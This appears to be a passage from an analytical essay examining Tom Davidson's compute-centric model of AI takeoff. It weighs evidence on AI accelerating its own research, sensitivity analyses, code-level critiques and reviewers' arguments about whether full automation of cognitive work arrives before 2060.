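By late 2026 there was some evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research, though most of it came from companies describing their own work. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February, but it used its own models to make the ratings (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that its researchers use AI heavily, but it doesn't show how much they gain from it.

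Even when AI does most of one task, overall productivity may rise much less. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems, but checking that code is now the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that gives the same result as Davidson's minimum increase. If writing code took up a third of a researcher's time and AI did 80% of it instantly, the researcher would get only about 1.4 times as much done.

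Surveys of staff give higher figures. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, and by October users of the company's best internal model reported a 12-fold gain. But METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging such things. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold.

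Public benchmarks can't settle the question either, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, because they measure what models can do, not how much faster researchers work with them. METR staff therefore spent eleven weeks at the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. The data included unreleased models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mainly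 by assisting researchers rather than working alone.

In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold but found no sustained twofold acceleration, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He adds that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate.

If METR's estimate is right, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than the headline figure, because computation kept growing at the same rate. Suppose Anthropic's training computation had been growing fivefold a year and its algorithms improving threefold, and that the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast, algorithmic progress would have to be about 3.2 times as fast. In Davidson's formula, AI would produce an increase of that size by doing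 between a third and two-thirds of the research tasks.

Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying they avoid showing competitors how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said it is hard to tell by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

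The published numbers also depend on METR's choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that including models from all developers reduces the speed-up to 1.4-fold, and that other variations give between 1.1 and 2.9. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* mentions METR's warnings that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

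Another possible explanation is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to these models. A new method like this can produce a burst of progress without any help from AI. But the first reasoning models came out about a year before October 2025, so they don't easily explain an acceleration that began then. Davidson's premise looks better supported than it did in 2023. AI seems to be speeding up research while people still direct the work, although the size of the effect is very uncertain.

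### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

Some forecasters expect AI's contribution to its own development to grow until progress no longer depends on adding people or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition for such self-sustaining acceleration. Each factor in it is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

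return to research × response of research to AI capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs have both been roughly tripling each year, so the return is about 1, a little below Davidson's 1.25. They put the response of capability to algorithms at about 6.5, based on the relation between ECI scores and training computation. The remaining factor must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, so one extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

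The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point adds about 9% (4^(1/16) − 1). Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Engineering productivity also overstates the effect on research as a whole, because research depends on computing as well as labour.

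But the 15% threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms have been improving tenfold a year. At that rate, if research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated gain. They also expect the gain per point to be rising.

Davidson's argument about 2060 doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration, which would have to continue even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed. In his model, both keep growing, and AI adds to them. Even a constant 1.3-fold speed-up would fit 13 years of progress into ten.

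A more serious problem for the premise is that AI may speed up only some kinds of progress. It could keep getting better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, including optimising its own algorithms, but improve much more slowly at the plumber's job. Benchmark scores would then rise faster and faster while AI remained far from parity. Progress on algorithms could also stall if AI can improve only part of the process. Suppose training consists of two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. Efficiency then roughly doubles, but it rises no further until someone improves the other step. However, Cunningham and his co-authors also suggest that a narrow system might discover algorithms that learn from very little data, which would help with almost every task.

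### Erdil's case for experiments and data as the bottleneck

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil doubts that AI will greatly speed up its own development before it has automated much of the economy. Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, thinks a researcher's job is as messy as other remote jobs, so he doesn't expect AI to master it much earlier. This contradicts Davidson's assumption that AI research is somewhat easier to automate. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI agents handled the engineering in two research projects without help but chose their experiments badly. However, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than the company's researchers 64% of the time.

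Erdil's main argument is that progress also requires experiments and real-world data. Without more chips, a thousand extra AI researchers would soon be waiting to run experiments. This is plausible, since about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. But researchers who tried to measure how well extra labour can make up for scarce computing got inconclusive results. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, though thezvi says its analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts.

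He also argues that many of the best ideas work only in very large training runs, so algorithms would improve more slowly if computing power stopped growing. In reply, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found such ideas because they expected ever larger runs, and that they might look for different ideas if the supply of chips were fixed.

Erdil concedes that his arguments against rapid self-improvement are "not very strong". He gives about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress speeds up tenfold for at least a few months while the supply of computing no more than doubles. Davidson gives a 65% chance of temporary runaway progress in algorithms on roughly fixed hardware, but his estimate is for the period after parity.

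The rest of Erdil's case concerns money and the cost of running AI. He estimates that people earn about $20 trillion a year from work that can be done remotely. If the chip maker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its earlier exponential rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. He expects growth to slow instead, as it did for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since. Technology companies' investment plans for 2026 show little sign of a slowdown yet. Revenue also measures how much people use AI, which can lag years behind what AI could do.

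He expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces, and calculates that the world could afford this in about 20 years. Davidson disagrees partly because he thinks training is harder, and meeting his high training requirement would leave far more hardware than that for running copies.

In April 2025, Erdil's median estimate for full automation of remote work was around 2045, and he gave a 30% chance of it happening within ten years. Parity in Davidson's sense would take longer because it includes the thinking in manual jobs. But Erdil also expects broad automation to speed up AI progress by paying for far more chips and data. He and Davidson both have medians in the 2040s, and they disagree mainly about how early AI will start to speed up its own progress.

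## What the model predicts under pessimistic inputs

The training requirement is the most uncertain input to the Full Takeoff Model, so the obvious test of the 2060 claim is to raise it. In Open Philanthropy's long summary, Davidson compares three scenarios with Bio Anchors. The middle one uses his best guesses, and the last assumes parity takes a thousand times as much effective compute.

| Training requirement (FLOP) | Effective FLOP gap (orders of magnitude) | 20% threshold (FLOP) | Date in Bio Anchors | Date in the Full Takeoff Model |
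|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 | 10³⁰ | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 10³² | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 | 10³³ | 2062 | 2050 |

The last column gives dates for full automation of cognitive work, while the Bio Anchors dates are for transformative AI, which Davidson assumes needs only a tenth as much computation. A like-for-like comparison would therefore show bigger differences. The summary also gives the difference in the last row as eight years, but the two dates are 12 years apart, so one of these figures must be wrong. If the error is in the model's date, that date should be 2054, which is still before 2060.

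The hard scenario is less pessimistic than its training requirement suggests. Between the second and third rows, the requirement rises a thousandfold, but the 20% threshold rises only tenfold because Davidson also widens the gap. Partly capable AI therefore starts to help almost as early as in the best-guess scenario. If he had kept the gap at four orders of magnitude, the threshold would have been 10³⁵ FLOP, and with a gap of one order of magnitude it would have been 10³⁸. He widens the gap because long training horizons would raise both the requirement and the gap. But the table omits a large requirement with a narrow gap, the combination he thinks is probably needed to avoid parity by 2060.

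### A large requirement with a narrow gap

Neither Davidson's summary nor his post, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, gives a date for this case. The post does report that if the training requirement stays fixed, making takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by three years.

His published figures are enough for a rough estimate. PaLM used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022. At the 3.6-fold annual growth he expected, the largest training run reaches about 10²⁹ effective FLOP in 2030. Suppose that spending on the largest run then grows 1.25-fold a year, and chips and algorithms each improve 1.3-fold. Effective compute doubles every year, roughly, which is 0.325 orders of magnitude. Once AI reaches the 20% threshold, it helps developers cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in five years, or 1.25 years for each. So

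year of full automation ≈ 2030 + (T − 29) ÷ 0.325 + 1.25 × G

where the 20% threshold is 10ᵀ FLOP and G is the gap in orders of magnitude.

For the three scenarios in the table, the formula gives 2037, 2044 and 2050, each within a year of the model's date. It also nearly reproduces the trade-off between a shorter takeoff and later full automation. Narrowing the gap by one order of magnitude shortens takeoff by 1.25 years and delays full automation by 1.8 years. The formula is far cruder than the simulation, but it seems good enough to estimate the missing case. With a requirement of 10³⁹ and a gap of one order of magnitude, it puts full automation in about 2059.

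So the case Davidson singled out as the main danger to his conclusion lands almost exactly on the deadline.

### Which assumptions push the date past 2060

The formula can also give rough dates for the other pessimistic cases Davidson lists: poor returns to research, spending that stops growing as a share of the economy, and AI that contributes little to AI research. The last column below uses a requirement of 10⁴² FLOP, ten times the evolution anchor.

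| Assumption | 10³⁶, gap of 4 | 10³⁹, gap of 6 | 10⁴², gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's best guesses otherwise | 2044 | 2050 | 2059 |
| Gap of one order of magnitude instead | 2050 | 2059 | 2068 |
| Training budgets stop growing in 2030 | 2050 | 2058 | 2071 |
| AI is no help in research | 2051 | 2060 | 2070 |
| Chips and algorithms improve at half speed from 2030 | 2052 | 2061 | 2075 |
| Half speed and a gap of one | 2060 | 2075 | 2089 |

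These figures are estimates, not model outputs. In the fourth row, crossing the gap takes three years per order of magnitude, because Davidson found that developers would need about 12 years to cross a gap of four orders of magnitude without AI's help. In the rows with slower growth, crossing the gap slows in the same proportion as everything else.

With the median computation requirement, the date reaches 2060 only when at least two of the pessimistic assumptions in the table are combined. With a requirement of 10³⁹, any one of them moves the date to within about two years of 2060. If parity takes more computation than all of evolution, the claim fails under any one of these assumptions and barely holds without any of them.

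Research budgets could also stop growing, which would be worse. Chips and algorithms would then improve by only about three orders of magnitude in 30 years, according to the estimate in the discussion of diminishing returns above. Starting from 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, with training budgets also frozen, the largest run would only just reach the best-guess 20% threshold by 2060. No other pessimistic assumption overturns the result by itself at the median requirement.

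All these dates are based on the growth Davidson expected in 2023. The earlier estimate from Epoch AI's measurements is that the largest training run reached 10²⁹ effective FLOP in about 2025, five years ahead of his schedule. If growth had dropped to his slower rates right after that, every date in the table would be five years earlier. With a requirement of 10³⁹, only the combination in the last row would then miss 2060. A research freeze beginning in 2030 would also have less effect, because the largest run would by then be close to the threshold at which AI starts to help.

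### Ten thousand runs with random inputs

Davidson used a Monte Carlo analysis to see how often pessimistic inputs coincide, since testing a few scenarios by hand doesn't show this. The analysis runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the institute wrote the model's code and ran the simulations, including 10,000 for the main analysis.

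Davidson chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value for every input except the training requirement, which comes from Cotra's distribution with the changes described earlier. Half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half, the draws are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. For the return to research on algorithms, the three values are 0.8, 1.25 and 5, so half of the draws fall between 0.8 and 1.25, a quarter between 1.25 and 2.5, and a quarter between 2.5 and 5.

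Besides the link between high requirements and wide gaps, Davidson built two other important correlations into the draws. When spending grows quickly in one area of AI, it usually grows quickly in the others. High requirements also tend to come with slower growth in investment, since a small budget is easier to multiply than a large one. This last correlation weakens the 2060 claim, because the runs with the highest requirements are often also the ones where investment grows most slowly.

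Some combinations of inputs contradict what people could already see in 2023. If parity takes 10²⁹ FLOP and the gap is six orders of magnitude, the 20% threshold is 10²³ FLOP, less than OpenAI used for GPT-3, so AI would already have been able to do a fifth of all cognitive work. Whenever a draw implied that AI could readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, the program kept the training requirement and redrew the other inputs. This lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude, but it probably has little effect on the odds for 2060, since the contradictions arise mainly when the requirement is low and parity comes early anyway.

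The table sets the results beside those of Davidson's run with the lower median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP.

| Share of runs | Full automation by, median requirement 10³⁶ | Full automation by, median requirement 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2025.7 | 2024.8 |
| 10% | 2029.6 | 2027 |
| 20% | 2032.7 | 2028.6 |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |
| 99% | 2100 or later | 2100 or later |

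The summary gives no figure for 2060. The earlier estimate of roughly 70%, based on a straight line between the 50% and 80% points, is probably slightly too low. More of the runs between those points should fall in the earlier years, because the dates spread out as they get later. Nearly 4% of the runs had full automation arriving before the end of 2026, but discarding them lowers the 2060 probability by only about one percentage point.

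About three runs in ten therefore don't reach full automation by 2060, and at least one in ten hasn't reached it by the end of the century. With the lower requirement, more than 90% of runs reach it by 2060. One commenter on Davidson's post thought most AI safety researchers would put the requirement between 10²⁹ and 10³³ FLOP, which would make the second column more relevant. Someone with Cotra's original views would use the first column.

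Most runs that miss 2060 probably do so because AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work arrives late, rather than because progress then stalls. A run that has such AI by 2040 misses 2060 only if takeoff lasts more than 20 years. Among the runs that finish before 2100, the median takeoff is 2.9 years, 10% of takeoffs last longer than 12.5 years, and 1% last longer than 28. By interpolation, roughly 5% last more than 20 years. Davidson writes in the post that he found it hard to get a takeoff of even ten years unless he assumed a requirement of at least 10³⁸ FLOP. But after adjusting for what the model leaves out, he gives about a 10% chance that takeoff lasts more than 20 years.

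Davidson points out two flaws in the sampling that have opposite effects. He thinks he made the correlations too strong, which exaggerates the extremes. But an input can never fall outside the range he chose, which cuts the extremes off. For example, if research on algorithms really brings only 0.5 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort, none of the 10,000 runs uses the correct value.

The output also varies between versions of the model. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, so differences of a couple of years between published dates mean very little.

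### Which inputs matter most

Davidson published a ranking of the inputs, but it concerns the length of takeoff and not the date of parity. In order, it runs:

1. the training requirement;
2. the effective FLOP gap;
3. how much extra researchers get in one another's way;
4. the return to research on algorithms;
5. how much easier it is to automate AI research than the rest of the economy;
6. how strongly the tasks AI can't do hold back research;
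7. how far longer thinking can make up for a smaller training run.

He obtained the ranking by moving one input at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value, which Epoch AI calls a "superficial sensitivity analysis". *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a detailed set of comments on Davidson's report, objects that keeping the other inputs at their defaults can be misleading, because an input may matter much more when the others change. The reviewer wanted the average effect of each input over many settings of the rest, and the effects of changing inputs in pairs. The table of pessimistic assumptions shows the problem. Halving the speed of research delays the predicted date by eight years when the requirement is 10³⁶, but by 16 when it is 10⁴².

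The training requirement still affects the date of parity most, and the gap probably comes second. With the gap fixed, each extra order of magnitude in the training requirement delays parity by about three years at the growth rate Davidson expected after 2030, and plausible requirements differ by more than ten orders of magnitude. Narrowing the gap from eight orders of magnitude to one would delay parity by about 13 years but make takeoff much shorter. An input that is "aggressive" in Davidson's ranking can therefore make parity by 2060 less likely.

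Davidson says his dates would come two to five years earlier if he assumed faster progress in algorithms, in line with most measurements available in 2023. His assumption that developers will spend a growing share of world output on training accounts for about two years of the difference from Bio Anchors. Both effects are smaller than the six years he attributes to help from AI itself.

The reviewer would rank longer thinking much higher than seventh. The version of the model under review left it out by default, which the reviewer thought was unreasonable because the results were so sensitive to it. According to one theoretical analysis, developers could use longer thinking to replace up to about three orders of magnitude of training. It saves about five years in Davidson's best-guess scenario, so leaving it out makes the published dates more pessimistic.

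The reviewer also thought Davidson had underestimated the gap. Several of Davidson's arguments, such as the comparison of brain sizes, show only that the gap is *at least* a certain size. Averaging these minimums gives too low an estimate, so he should have taken the largest. If the reviewer is right and the training requirement stays the same, parity comes sooner than in Davidson's best-guess scenario.

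### Rerunning the model with newer data

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who helped Davidson write the post, tried his own inputs as soon as the model was online. With a training requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the model projected that AI would automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, with runaway progress beginning in mid-2028.

The most detailed rerun, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, dates from early 2025. It replaces Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements, so effective compute grows about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold as in the interactive version of the model. It also lowers the training requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³².

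| Inputs changed | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The starting date of 2040 comes from the interactive version of the model. It is a few years earlier than Davidson's best guess of 2044 and the median of 2043 in his main analysis. The two changes together bring the date forward by less than the sum of their separate effects, because lowering the requirement by an order of magnitude brings the date forward by fewer years when growth is fast. The result also depends on how someone enters the new growth rates. Crox used a similar figure and got 2030 without lowering the requirement, more than four years earlier than the date in the second row.

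Faster growth is now well documented, so only the second change needs examining. The author estimates that the best systems of late 2024 represented about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, AI that can do all tasks requires about six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP than AI that can do 1% of them. The gap is slightly smaller starting from 2.5%, and multiplying 10²⁷ by it gives a requirement of 2 × 10³² effective FLOP for AI that can do all tasks.

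The estimate of 2.5% is very uncertain. The author considers anything from 1% to 10% reasonable and admits that the figure is hard to ground in data. One piece of evidence is a METR test in which AI systems matched human researchers on engineering problems when both had about four hours. But people improved much more than the systems did with more time, and engineering is only part of research.

A second problem is that the calculation uses AI research to set the requirement for every cognitive task, though Davidson expects AI research to be easier to automate than the wider economy. If AI could do 2.5% of that research in 2024, it could probably do a smaller share of all cognitive work, and so had further to go than the calculation implies before it could match the plumber's judgement.

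This way of estimating also reverses the effect of the gap. If the training requirement is fixed, a wider gap brings parity sooner, but the rerun fixes what AI can do today, so a wider gap delays parity. Davidson mentions the same reasoning in his best case for slow takeoff, where he suggests using the gap to set a minimum for the training requirement instead of using the requirement to set a maximum for the gap. This becomes the more natural way to estimate as evidence accumulates about what existing systems can do. Sceptics can also use it to argue that the tasks AI still fails at are many orders of magnitude harder than those it has mastered, which is a better argument for them than a narrow gap.

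The author tests a mild form of that argument. In the conservative scenario, the systems of 2024 could do only 1% of AI research, and the gap between that and full automation is eight orders of magnitude instead of six, which raises the requirement to about 10³⁵. Growth also slows sharply, and by the early 2030s physical computation and algorithms each improve only 1.5-fold a year. Full automation still arrives in 2035 or 2036, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the central scenario and 2026 in an aggressive one. The author worked out these scenarios in a spreadsheet that leaves out most of the model's feedback from AI to research and adds a speed-up by hand near the end. All three scenarios are illustrative, and the conservative one isn't a worst case.

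In the central scenario, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research by the end of 2026, half of it by the end of 2027, and all of the economy's cognitive work by the end of 2028. The 2026 forecast looks close to being met, since Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its research, though people still supervised that work. The 2028 forecast looks much less likely, because an AI that completes 12% of long professional tasks, and none of those in law, would have to improve enormously in two years.

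Even so, the rerun could be wrong by 30 years and the 2060 claim would still hold. If effective compute had grown only 2.25-fold a year since 2024, the rate the conservative scenario eventually slows to, and AI contributed nothing to that growth, the largest training run would still gain more than 12 orders of magnitude by 2060. Parity would come later than 2060 only if the gap between the AI of 2024 and AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks were about twice Davidson's best guess, measured in orders of magnitude.

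## What a robust model result does not establish

Davidson's 10,000 runs use different inputs but the same equations, so the way AI takes over tasks and the way investors respond to it never change. Varying the inputs shows how much the result depends on the numbers, but it doesn't test the model's structure, meaning which factors it includes and how it connects them. For example, developers don't run out of training data in any of the runs, because the model doesn't include it as a factor.

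Changing an input can sometimes approximate a change in the model's structure. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Davidson says he gave the returns to research a wide range because the historical link between spending and progress might break down. He also calls the model's omission of companies' incentives to invest a significant weakness. AI companies might capture so little of the value they create that they could never pay for training runs much above $5 billion. A user can approximate that limit by freezing the training budget in 2030, which by the earlier estimate delays parity by only about six years at the median requirement.

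Other omissions are harder to imitate. For example, the model assumes that workers replaced by AI move immediately to the remaining tasks. Davidson concedes that this is wrong when AI takes over a whole occupation, such as trucking, and that delays would slow takeoff. He expects the effect to be small because most of the acceleration comes from AI research, where he doesn't expect AI to take over whole jobs in the same way.

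### How the code links easy tasks to hard ones

A critic who read the model's code found a less visible assumption. Users enter the training requirement and the effective FLOP gap, and the code works out how much effective compute AI needs for every smaller share of cognitive tasks. If the training requirement is 10ᴿ FLOP and the gap is G orders of magnitude, then

exponent for a given share of tasks = R − k × G ÷ 7

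where k is 4 for 50% of tasks, 7 for 20%, 8.5 for 10%, 9.5 for 5% and 10.5 for the very first tasks. The code fills in the values between these points by interpolation.

Suppose a user decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more computation than Davidson thought, but keeps the estimate for the easier ones. To keep the 20% threshold at 10³² FLOP, the user has to raise the requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ and the gap from four orders of magnitude to seven.

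| Share of cognitive tasks | FLOP needed, gap of 4 | FLOP needed, gap of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ | 10³⁵ |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| First tasks | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁸ |

The model now treats the easiest tasks as easier, although the user never specified that. Below the 20% threshold, k is greater than 7, so widening the gap lowers the exponent by more than the higher requirement raises it. Investors wake up when AI can do 6% of tasks, which now takes only about a tenth as much effective compute. In the interactive version of the model, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, so this tenfold reduction brings wake-up forward by about 2.5 years. The critic got the same answer by running the model with the hardest tasks made harder.

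Wake-up can come earlier even when the 20% threshold rises. Starting from Kokotajlo's inputs, the critic raised the requirement from 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP to 10³³ and widened the gap from two orders of magnitude to five. This more than tripled the 20% threshold, but wake-up came earlier.

The critic rewrote the code so that the thresholds for 10% and 5% of tasks are fixed fractions, about 14% and 4%, of the threshold for 20% of tasks. With Davidson's best guesses, the two versions roughly agree. With the harder requirement, wake-up in the rewritten version stays where it was, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of 8.6. Some of that difference comes from another part of the rewrite, which puts the threshold for half of all tasks at about 5 × 10³⁶ FLOP instead of 10³⁵. AI therefore spends longer able to help with only a minority of the work.

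The two versions also give different results when the hardest tasks turn out to be easy for AI. Suppose AI reaches the 20% threshold at 10³² FLOP and a new technique then lets it do everything else almost at once. In Davidson's version, wake-up comes three years later than with his best guesses, and full automation comes only a little over a year sooner. In the rewritten version, the wake-up date doesn't change and full automation comes 3.4 years sooner.

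Davidson, who commented on a draft of the critique, argued that if the tasks above the 20% threshold are close together in difficulty, the tasks below it probably are too. The critic accepts that the rewritten code loses this connection. But the original code doesn't match Davidson's own views either. He wrote that the step from 1% of tasks to 20% is probably at least roughly as big as the step from 20% to 100%, while in his code it is less than half as big. When the critic adjusted the rewritten version to fit this view, its dates moved earlier by slightly more than two years.

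The link matters most to the 2060 claim in Davidson's hard scenario, which assumes a requirement of 10³⁹ FLOP and a gap of six. By the formula in the code, wake-up in this scenario takes only about twice as much effective compute as in his best-guess scenario, but in the critic's version it takes ten times as much. Davidson's date for this scenario is 2050, so a delay of a few years would still leave it well before 2060, but would push the variants that landed on 2058 and 2060 past the deadline.

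### A different way to combine chips and algorithms

Structural mistakes can also make a forecast too late. Davidson multiplies physical computation by algorithmic efficiency, so a better algorithm is worth the same factor in a small training run as in a huge one. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* cites evidence that better algorithms are worth more at larger scales. It compares transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design. In published scaling laws, the two do equally well at about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and beyond that

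LSTM computation ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁸) = (transformer computation ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁸))^1.18

for the same level of performance. By this formula, switching to transformers is worth a factor of about ten in a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,400 in a run of 10³⁶. Someone who measured the advantage at the smaller scale would underestimate it roughly 150-fold at the larger one. At the growth rate Davidson expected after 2030, that is worth six or seven years. The reviewer suggests that three such advances could add up to a factor of several million.

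This calculation extends a result about two designs to training runs far larger than any yet done, so the size of the effect is speculative. The reviewer worried more broadly that the equations could be "completely off", just as a forecaster in 1750 who didn't know about electricity might have misjudged the industrial revolution.

The reviewer proposed starting the model in 2012 and checking its predictions for the next ten years, but admitted that Davidson probably chose some inputs to fit those years. Crox's later comparison with Epoch AI's measurements is a useful check of the assumed growth rates, but not of the equations for how automation increases investment and speeds up research.

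### Rules that hold in the model but perhaps not in the world

In Davidson's model, a slower takeoff means earlier parity for a given training requirement, and he presents this as a general lesson. The critic who read the code objects that this holds in the real world only if whatever slows takeoff leaves the other inputs unchanged.

Practical obstacles could make the later tasks hard to automate, widening the gap from four orders of magnitude to seven. The same obstacles could make it harder for plentiful AI work on one research task to compensate for scarce human work on another. The critic represents this by lowering ρ for research from −0.5 to −1.25. AI that does half of the research tasks could then raise output at most 3.5-fold, instead of eightfold. If adopting AI is expensive, businesses might also buy only models that are cheap to run, so the critic removes the option of making up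 for less training with longer thinking. Together, the three changes slow takeoff and delay parity, although the training requirement stays the same.

Longer thinking saves about five years in Davidson's best-guess scenario, so removing it may account for much of that delay. But even one plausible combination like this shows that the rule doesn't always hold.

The likelihood of the worst cases also depends on how the inputs are linked. At the median requirement, neither frozen training budgets nor half-speed progress in chips and algorithms delayed parity past 2060 by itself. Together, they delay it to 2071 by the same rough formula. If each had a 20% chance and they were unrelated, the chance of both would be 4%. If a single investment crash would cause both, that chance could be as high as 20%. Davidson's random draws link spending across different areas of AI, so they capture some of this,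 but they can't capture a link that he didn't think of.

The critic also questions Davidson's claim that takeoff can't last more than ten years unless parity is very hard to reach. AI might quickly master the easy tasks but then lack good data for the rest, and disappointed investors would leave. Takeoff could then last for decades even if the required computation were modest. This can't happen in the model, where investment speeds up after wake-up and data never run short. Davidson's failure to find long takeoffs by adjusting the inputs is therefore not evidence against this scenario.

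New kinds of work are a further problem because the model's list of tasks is fixed. Davidson suggests accounting for new tasks by including them in the training requirement and making the remaining human tasks a more severe bottleneck. The critic points out that the new tasks depend on what AI has already taken over and when. To choose the inputs, a user would therefore have to guess much of the history that the model is supposed to forecast.

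### Five arguments for later dates

In *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, Trent Kannegieter accepts that automation, investment and research reinforce one another, but gives five reasons to expect the process to take longer.

| Obstacle | Size of the effect |
|---|---|
| Training data become worse or harder to get | Years of delay, and some sectors may escape automation |
| Present methods can't reason abstractly | Delay until researchers find new methods, with no estimate of how long |
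| Automation adds less to output than Davidson assumes | Output perhaps 1.5 times as high, instead of twice, when AI does half of all tasks |
| Extra researchers duplicate one another's work | Five years |
| China invades Taiwan | About 20 months |

The five-year figure comes from changing one input in the interactive model, which moves its date from 2040 to 2045. Davidson raises research effort to the power 0.7 to allow for crowding, so doubling the effort produces about 1.6 times as much progress. Kannegieter cites a study of machine learning that puts the power between 0.02 and 0.13. At 0.1, the value that gives the 2045 date, doubling the effort produces only 7% more progress.

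Davidson replied that such estimates may exaggerate the problem for AI. As a field grows, salaries rise and the average quality of new researchers falls, which makes extra spending look less productive. Copies of an AI system don't get worse as their number grows. Another commenter made the same change with faster settings and found a delay of two or three years.

Kannegieter imagines a trader who earns a bank $150,000 a year and costs it $100,000. The bank would replace the trader with a program that earns $140,000 and needs no salary, even though the program produces less. Davidson agreed that his assumptions about output were "aggressive and unrealistic", but thought that the share of output people invest matters much more. If output is 1.5 times its old level instead of double, investing the same share gives a training budget only a quarter smaller, which means a delay of about five months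 at the growth rate he expected after 2030. The delay could be longer if lower-quality AI also did worse research.

The estimate for Taiwan covers only the time other manufacturers would need to catch up with TSMC's current technology, not the much longer time it could take to replace the lost factories. Kannegieter cites a forecast of a 40% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2035 from Metaculus, a site where people make and score predictions.

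Adding the five years and the 20 months to the interactive model's date of 2040 gives about 2047. Only the arguments about data and abstraction could overturn the 2060 claim, and Kannegieter does not quantify either. Both concern the model's structure, because if either is right, more computation would not be enough.

Besides the shortage of workplace records described earlier, the data argument includes a worry about existing text. As AI-written text fills the internet, models may train on one another's mistakes and lose the rarer kinds of human writing. Davidson answered that AI-generated data might end up better than random internet text. Kannegieter wanted to see evidence that such data could stay accurate and keep the variety of the original.

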